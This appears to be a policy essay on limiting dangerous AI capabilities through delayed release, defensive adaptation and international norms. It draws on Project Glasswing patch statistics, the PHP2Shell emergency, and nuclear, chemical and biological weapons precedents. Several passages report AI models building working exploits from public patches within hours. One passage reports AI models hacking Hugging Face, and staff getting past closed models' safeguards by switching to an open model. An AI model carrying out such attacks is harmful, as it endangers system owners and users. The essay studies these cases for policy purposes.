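Suppose a successful theft is worth $50,000. If an attempt costs $1,000, defenders can deter it by pushing the success rate below 2%. If an attempt costs $40, they have to push the rate below 0.08%. A defence can therefore stop nearly every attack without deterring attackers, and if they make enough attempts, some will succeed.

Attackers can also look for a weaker target. If a bank improves its security, a gang may attack a school instead. Fixing software that the bank and the school both use avoids this problem because it protects everyone who installs the fix.

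### When defence scales better than attack

Software defences can scale very well because each extra copy of a fix costs almost nothing. Defenders can also search for flaws with the same tools attackers use. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated testing programs have found flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could use these programs for free, but they mostly helped defenders, who have deeper access to their own systems and the money to run the tests.

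Biological defences are much harder to copy. Moderna chose the genetic sequence for its covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. The company then had to manufacture every dose, and health workers had to inject it. In software both the attack and the defence can spread by copying, but in biology usually only the attack can, because a contagious virus copies itself.

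| | Software flaw | Contagious virus |
|---|---|---|
| Designing a specific defence | Hours to months | Days to years, then trials |
| Protecting one more user or person | Almost free | Another dose, and someone to give it |
| Who can hold it up | Owners who don't install the patch | Factories, regulators, clinics, people who refuse |
| After a late response | Restore from backups, though stolen data stays stolen | Nobody can bring back the dead |

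The comparison overstates software's advantage in some cases. A web browser updates itself, but updating a hospital scanner or a power station's controls may require an engineer's visit and a shutdown, and the manufacturer may no longer exist.

Some biological defences also avoid the worst delays because they don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. Toner suggests, as examples rather than expert recommendations, stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and developing antivirals and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Masks and monitoring would still take months or years to buy and install, but a government can do that before an attack.

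Defenders may also have newer models than attackers do, which Toner thinks can help somewhat in some cases. A newer model can find a software flaw before an older one does. It can also speed up vaccine design, but in 2020 design took less time than the other steps in producing a vaccine.

### What defenders did with early access

The clearest trial of an adaptation buffer began on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say the project was meant to give defenders a head start before attackers had similar models. The head start lasted about five months, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3.

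Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the delay to fix security bugs. According to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*, Mozilla fixed 423 in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

Progress was much slower in the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned itself. Many of these are small programs that volunteers maintain and other software depends on. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count, which stood as follows on 2 November:

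| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Critics use a lower figure for the last row. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September. Excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) counts 4,866 other flaws in the ledger that Anthropic had reported but not marked as fixed, and 193 that it had yet to report.

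Both counts are right. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, and that 217 of those have the status "fixed". So about 400 of the 4,866 seem to have patches. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, which may explain its harsh tone but does not make its numbers wrong.

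Even by the higher figure, maintainers had patched only 12% of the reported flaws. If all 629 patches came in the seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers patched about 90 flaws a month and would need about four years to patch the remaining 4,458. This estimate is crude because Anthropic sent many of the reports recently and some are mistaken.

Mistaken reports are part of the reason for the delay, because maintainers have to spend time examining them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports without an independent check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

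AI has therefore made it much cheaper to find flaws, but people still have to check them, write patches and get users to install them. Anthropic identifies this human work as the bottleneck. Mozilla employed engineers who knew the code, and its product updates itself, while a volunteer maintainer may not have the time to do this work or any way to reach users. Defenders who get early access to a model may need money and staff at the same time.

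EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027, down from its usual 90 days. A shorter deadline puts pressure on maintainers who have been slow to act, but if maintainers are already overwhelmed, attackers could learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

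### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites, released emergency patches for two flaws known as PHP2Shell. Either flaw let an attacker take over a web server without logging in.

*PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers noticed the bugs in 2024, but nobody fixed them because they looked impossible to exploit. In 2026 a team at the security firm Calif, working with AI, built attacks that used them. Many software projects have similar lists of bugs that were dismissed as harmless. Often the reason was only that an attack would take more skill and patience than anyone was likely to spend, and that reasoning becomes unreliable when AI can readily supply both.

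The defenders' head start was imperfect. Heaton (2026) reports in *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today* that Amazon found an attempted attack from 17 October, four days before the announcement. Installing the patch on the 22nd therefore didn't guarantee that a server was clean. Dowling (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* that Britain took 32 government services offline, mostly as a precaution while staff installed patches.

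The wave of mass hacking many people feared was largely averted. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. It is hard to tell, because a successful defence and a false alarm both end with little damage. The flaws were real and at least one attacker had tried to use them, so the rush to patch was reasonable. But website owners can't take their services offline for each of the thousands of flaws that AI is now finding.

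### When a patch shows attackers where to look

A patch can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox exploited the patch gap, the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' computers.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in the test against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It had up to 48 hours for each version and once needed only 12. Firefox now ships updates every week, so an attacker could have days to use the exploit.

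The test also showed some strengths of the defence. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments before it could attack a version for $1,000. Spending a similar sum on Google's Chrome browser produced no successful attack. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also relied on another flaw that was not yet public, which Mozilla fixed after Epoch AI reported it. Ament and colleagues do not say whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

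The patch gap is wider on office computers. SecurityWeek reports an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview took at most 18 hours to build working attacks from eight Windows patches. Windows patches typically take seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's managed computers, and some computers don't restart to install them until day 11.

A patch is easy to copy but takes time to install, and that delay matters more when attacks take only hours to build. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, then release them faster. Both steps are easy compared with controlling who can download a model, but open-source projects will find secrecy difficult because they normally work in public.

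### Why attackers use so few flaws

KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

Even if attackers exploit a constant share of recorded flaws, the number they exploit grows as more flaws are recorded. At 1.4%, they would have used about 670 of the flaws recorded in 2025 and about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026 by mid-November, roughly twice as many.

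Flaws found by AI seem to attract fewer attacks so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported that figure in July. By November, VulnCheck knew of attacks using only two of the 442 recorded flaws that it credits to Anthropic. Recent flaws have had less time to attract attackers, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) suggests that attackers who want to use a flaw usually start quickly.

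Attackers also have limited time, and they choose flaws that are worth the effort. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes how they targeted OpenEMR, medical-records software that an estimated 100,000 providers use. In November, VulnCheck set up decoy servers running the software. Attacks began within 24 hours of the flaws entering the public catalogue, and over the next 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from just 12 internet addresses.

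The low share of flaws that attackers exploit helps defenders only if they can guess which ones attackers will choose and patch those first. Total damage could be high even if the share is low, since a single flaw in PHP could expose more than two-thirds of the web. The share may also rise, because AI agents can try flaws that human criminals would not have bothered with.

### Resilience or extraordinary powers?

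Kapoor and Narayanan make a political case for resilience as well as a practical one. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI develops dangerous abilities its developers don't foresee and that governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from selling such products.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, an intervention is more extraordinary the more it has of three features:

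- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, not harm that has occurred.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as developers instead of attackers.
- It bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order.

Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would grow. Because the gap between closed and open models is only a few months, a government serious about nonproliferation would have to license models, restrict open releases and perhaps control where researchers may work. The next powerful technology would lead to calls for the same controls. They cite the US government's attempt to restrict encryption software, which it feared would help criminals. Courts and officials eventually lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

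They also consider nonproliferation brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it. Resilience spreads protection across many places. They would extend AI security testing to schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, pay experts to find flaws in other products besides those of technology companies, and improve the screening of DNA orders.

These measures are more like controls than the argument suggests. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen their customers is precautionary and burdens companies that have attacked nobody, so it has two of the three features. It is easier to accept because it is narrow and a legislature would pass it in the ordinary way, but the same could be true of a temporary law against releasing models with serious biological capabilities.

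The best objection to relying on resilience is that some harms leave no time to adapt. Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the internet, where defences improved after worms had caused billions of dollars in damage. They admit that attackers had the advantage for a while. People could recover from those attacks and learn from them, whereas a pandemic might kill millions before anyone could learn from it. Bernardi and colleagues likewise warn that adaptation may come too late if damage is permanent, and note that society took decades to act on the harms of smoking.

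Resilience also depends on many organisations doing their jobs well, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US federal government is bad at arranging this. They think this is one reason restrictions on a few companies look attractive. They recommend improving ordinary government, which is good advice, but the improvements may take longer than the buffer lasts.

The evidence from 2026 supports them more in hacking than in biology. Defenders coped with the arrival of GLM-5.3 and with the PHP emergency, though not comfortably. Nobody has run a comparable test of biological defences, and the covid vaccine took eleven months even with enormous funding and public urgency. The case for restricting release until the defence is ready is stronger where a mistake would be irreversible and the defence takes years to build.

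### What a delay is worth

Controls and defences make each other more useful. Suppose a control delays attackers from getting a hacking capability, and defenders meanwhile repair a fixed share of the remaining weak systems each month. The table shows how many systems are still weak when attackers get the capability.

| Share repaired each month | After a 5-month delay | After a 10-month delay |
|---|---|---|
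| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% |
| 30% | 17% | 3% |

If defenders do nothing, a longer delay only postpones the attacks. If they repair 10% of the remaining weak systems each month, doubling the delay leaves 35% of systems weak. Tripling the repair rate instead leaves 17% weak, with no extra delay. Faster repair may also be easier to achieve than a longer delay, since doubling the delay from a cost barrier requires a government to square the barrier.

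The same numbers show why defenders still need the control. At 30% a month, every system is weak on the first day, so all of them would be unprepared if everyone got the capability at once. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for only two weeks while selected security partners tried the model. Two weeks is long enough for most managed Windows computers to receive a finished patch, but far too short for volunteers to work through thousands of reported flaws.

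Biological defences improve in steps. A half-built vaccine factory protects nobody, so a delay that ends before the factory opens may achieve almost nothing, while a slightly longer one could save many lives. Governments that restrict biological AI models should therefore plan the delay around the slowest defence they need, and start building that one first.

Defences also make it safer to let a control expire. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a society that has adapted can allow more open development and get more of its benefits. If a government announced which defences had to be in place before it would lift a temporary restriction, developers would have a reason to help build them, and the restriction would be harder to make permanent.

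## Norms against building, releasing and using dangerous capabilities

A norm is a shared expectation about how people in a certain position ought to behave. Norms make fewer people willing to attempt or assist an attack, whereas controls and defences make an attack harder to carry out.

A norm can change what people want, since most biologists would be ashamed to work on a weapon however much it paid. It can also change what they expect of others. A government that trusts its neighbours not to build a weapon has less reason to build one itself, and Asterisk describes how Latin American states reassured one another by declaring their region free of nuclear weapons in 1967. A norm also affects what others will punish. Many governments will join sanctions against a state for using nerve gas, but few will for an ordinary artillery barrage. In the earlier inequality, *sG* > (*p* − *r*)*C*, shame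 lowers the gain *G* and outrage raises the chance of punishment *p*.

Norms can apply to using a weapon, possessing it or passing it on, and one may be strong where another is weak.

| | Use | Possession | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A taboo, but no ban that the nuclear states accept | Banned for most states | Banned by the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Chemical weapons | Banned since 1925 | Banned since 1997 | Banned since 1997 |
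| Biological weapons | Banned since 1925 | Banned since 1975 | Banned since 1975 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | Attacks are already crimes | Generally legal | Publishing weights is generally legal and often admired |

### How deep is the nuclear taboo?

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that fear of retaliation can't fully explain this, because the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea, Vietnam or the 1991 Gulf War, against enemies that had none. Some of her best evidence comes from officials who resented the taboo. In March 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that the taboo would somehow have to be destroyed, which suggests they didn't feel free to ignore it.

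Other explanations fit some of the same cases. Before the Gulf War, General Colin Powell had his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. He later wrote that damaging a single armoured division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of weapons, which is a practical rather than a moral objection. Some scholars therefore prefer the term "tradition of non-use". On this view, leaders weigh the disadvantages of a nuclear strike, including the precedent it would set, and so far they have always judged that these outweigh the benefits.

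Survey experiments have tried to separate the two explanations. In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans whether they preferred a nuclear or a conventional strike to destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory. When both were equally likely to work, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work, about half did. In a 2017 study by Sagan and Valentino, roughly 60% approved of a nuclear attack on an Iranian city that would kill two million civilians but save 20,000 American soldiers.

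Respondents seem to have weighed the consequences of a strike rather than followed a taboo. But they risked nothing by approving an imaginary strike, and officials who would have to order a real one may feel differently. Still, if people's aversion to a weapon weakens as it becomes more useful, a norm against an AI capability may weaken as the capability improves.

### How states broke the chemical and biological bans

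The bans on chemical and biological weapons cover more than the nuclear taboo does, and governments have broken them more often. In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, on the outskirts of Damascus. Western governments blamed the Syrian army. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

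Chemical attacks in Syria continued. International investigators found the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base in response to the attack. Later that year Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021.

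Syria denied using chemical weapons, which suggests that it knew the norm mattered to others. The government lost most of its declared stockpile and faced air strikes for violating the norm, but that was not enough to stop a regime that was fighting for survival and had a protector on the Security Council. The same investigators found that the Islamic State, which had no seat at the United Nations to lose and no stockpile to declare, had used mustard gas.

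The Soviet Union broke the biological ban on a much larger scale. It helped write the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The programme employed tens of thousands of people and used a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, as cover. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which Soviet officials blamed on tainted meat. Western governments learned the size of the programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

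Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat, wrote that he believed the United States was also violating the Biological Weapons Convention until he toured American sites in 1991. A norm can't reassure governments about their rivals if they can't check whether those rivals comply, and the convention has never had inspectors. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons for the lack of inspectors: biological research involves both governments and private industry, laboratories all over the world can do it, and most of it has peaceful uses. All three are also true of AI.

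### Resolution 1540 in practice

The chemical and biological weapons conventions mainly bind governments, so the Security Council used Resolution 1540 to require governments to pass laws that apply to non-state actors. These laws must cover people who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, as well as their accomplices and financiers. In a country that has passed such a law, someone who knowingly adapted an AI model to help terrorists make a virus could be committing a crime, even though the model is on no control list. The resolution does not cover cyberattacks.

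More than 180 of the UN's 193 members have sent at least one report to the committee that oversees the resolution. The committee compares each country's laws and procedures with a checklist of several hundred items. In its 2016 review, the committee found progress since 2011 but also large gaps, especially in accounting for and securing biological materials.

Those reports cover legislation more than enforcement. The committee has a small group of experts, depends largely on what governments tell it, and can't punish a country that does nothing. It can match countries that need help with others that offer it, which helps where the obstacle is a lack of money or trained staff. The Security Council has extended the committee's mandate to 2032. Resolution 1540 has made it normal for a state to have laws against private weapons of mass destruction, but a terrorist can still look for a country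 that doesn't enforce them.

### Whom a norm can bind when capability is cheap

Even violent groups respond to norms to some extent. In 2003 a Saudi cleric, Nasir al-Fahd, wrote a religious justification for using weapons of mass destruction, which would have been unnecessary if all jihadists already approved of using them. After a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major American fuel pipeline, in May 2021, the gang responsible said it only wanted money and did not mean to cause problems for society. Several criminal forums then banned advertisements for ransomware. The forums' operators probably acted more from fear of the police than from shame, but public outrage was part of why the police were paying attention.

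Some people will reject any norm, and more of them gain a capability as it spreads. Educating the public or condemning attacks more strongly might halve the number of people willing to attack, but the release of an open-weight model could much more quickly increase the number of them who are able to.

Norms are more likely to stop an attack when the attacker needs help. If an attack takes five helpers and each has an even chance of agreeing, all five agree only about 3% of the time. Anyone who refuses may also call the police. If AI does the work of four of them, the attacker needs only one person to agree, and the chance of that is 50%. Falling costs therefore weaken norms in two ways, by adding potential attackers and by removing people who might have objected.

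Relatives and neighbours can still intervene. The American mathematician Ted Kaczynski worked alone and posted bombs for 17 years. The FBI caught him in 1996 because his brother recognised his writing and reported him.

An attacker who rejects every norm may still depend on institutions that accept them. Developers decide which models to publish, cloud companies decide whose work to run, and journals and funders influence which research gets done. These institutions have reputations to protect and staff who can object or resign. States that host them can also turn a norm into law.

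Biologists have shown that researchers can hold back from developing a dangerous capability before it exists. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules of ordinary life, which might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They asked funders not to support the work. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. Giving up the research was relatively easy because nobody was close to making a mirror bacterium or earning money from one.

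Restraint is harder to agree on once research has produced results. In 2011 a US advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave details out of two papers on how bird flu could spread between mammals. Researchers voluntarily paused the work, and after months of argument the journals published both papers in full in 2012.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have adopted norms mainly by making voluntary promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below those thresholds. Each company sets its own thresholds and largely judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3, which has hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos Preview, doesn't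 necessarily break the promise, because Z.ai may not consider that risk intolerable.

Companies can also revise their promises. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. That April OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the danger. Stating this exception openly is better than quietly breaking a promise, but it makes OpenAI's restraint depend on what its least careful rival does.

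Chief executives of AI companies still defend restraint in public. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI told a UN Security Council session in September 2026 that the company had slowed its AI development before and would do so again. His statement at least contradicts the common excuse that competition makes slowing down impossible.

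A norm against releasing a dangerous model is fragile because one release is enough to defeat it. If each of *n* developers holds back with probability *a*, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is

*a*^*n*

If each developer independently has a 90% chance of holding back (*a* = 0.9), all of them hold back 73% of the time when there are three, 35% when there are ten, and 4% when there are thirty. A developer may go ahead even if none of them is reckless. When many well-meaning people can each take a risky step alone, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the "unilateralist's curse".

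In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. By August, two graduate students had built a similar model with about $50,000 worth of computing, and in November OpenAI released the full model. The delay gave researchers nine months to look for misuse, and OpenAI reported finding no strong evidence of it. Staged release has since become more common. Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders, and Z.ai first gave security partners two weeks with GLM-5.3. Moonshot took a different precaution by filtering hacking material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data.

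Developers also disagree about whether holding back is the responsible choice. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a website that hosts open-weight models, told the Security Council that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer. Roytburg reports that when its staff tried to defend themselves with closed American models, the safeguards blocked them, so they used an open Chinese model instead. Delangue considers control of AI by a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. The nuclear taboo never faced a movement that saw sharing the weapons as a public service.

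### What governments have agreed

Governments have mostly agreed only to discuss dangerous AI capabilities. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned that the most advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular concerns, but set no limits on building, releasing or using AI.

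The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety. Former US officials told Chow that such talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

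Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel or what each side would tell the other. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) point out in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit produced no formal AI agreement.

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this will work. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not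 defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

Keeping humans in charge of military decisions is in each country's own interest. As Fujimoto and Benz observe, a government may distrust its adversary's commanders and still prefer them to a machine that pursues military goals without compassion. But a norm of human control covers how armies use AI, so it doesn't stop a company from publishing a model that a small group could misuse.

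At the Security Council, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system. The ban would add little new law, since biological weapons are already illegal however someone makes them. But it would be useful because almost every country could accept it, which would give them a reason to discuss what developers must do to prevent such use.

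Countries seem far from agreeing on stricter rules. Roytburg reports that Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. In July China launched an AI cooperation organisation with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Pakistan, a founding member, warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Many countries made a similar complaint about nuclear controls, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty addressed it by promising access to peaceful nuclear technology.

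### Can a norm last without verification?

*Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* argues that states are unlikely to develop strong norms against AI cyberweapons. These weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and they give small states unusual leverage. Inspection is also self-defeating, because a government that reveals a secret software flaw loses the weapon once others fix the flaw. A ban would not restrain rogue states and criminals, who are the most willing to take risks, and it might make defenders complacent.

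In July 2015, a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. But that December, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Fujimoto and Benz describe how nuclear inspectors distinguished two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, only one of which was banned, by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable test can show what an AI model will do. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of limits. The new US–Chinese incident channel is one such measure.

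Asterisk advises people who worry about AI not to despair if the first rules are weak, because the nuclear rules took three decades to harden, with help from shocks such as India's 1974 test. The comparison suggests that governments can eventually build strong norms, but it assumes that they have time. Open-weight models now match a given hacking ability within months, so even a norm that formed ten times faster than the nuclear one would arrive after several generations of models. The nuclear taboo also grew out of the horror of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and no AI-enabled attack has yet shocked the world in a similar way.

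Some kinds of conduct are easier to verify than others, however. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a laboratory has a dangerous model or a government has secretly used one, but everyone can see when a company publishes a model's weights and whether it let independent testers examine the model first. A norm that developers must wait for outside tests before releasing a model would therefore be much easier to enforce than a norm against possessing a dangerous model. Governments would still have to agree on which results should stop a release, and China would have to take part, since its companies publish the strongest open-weight models.
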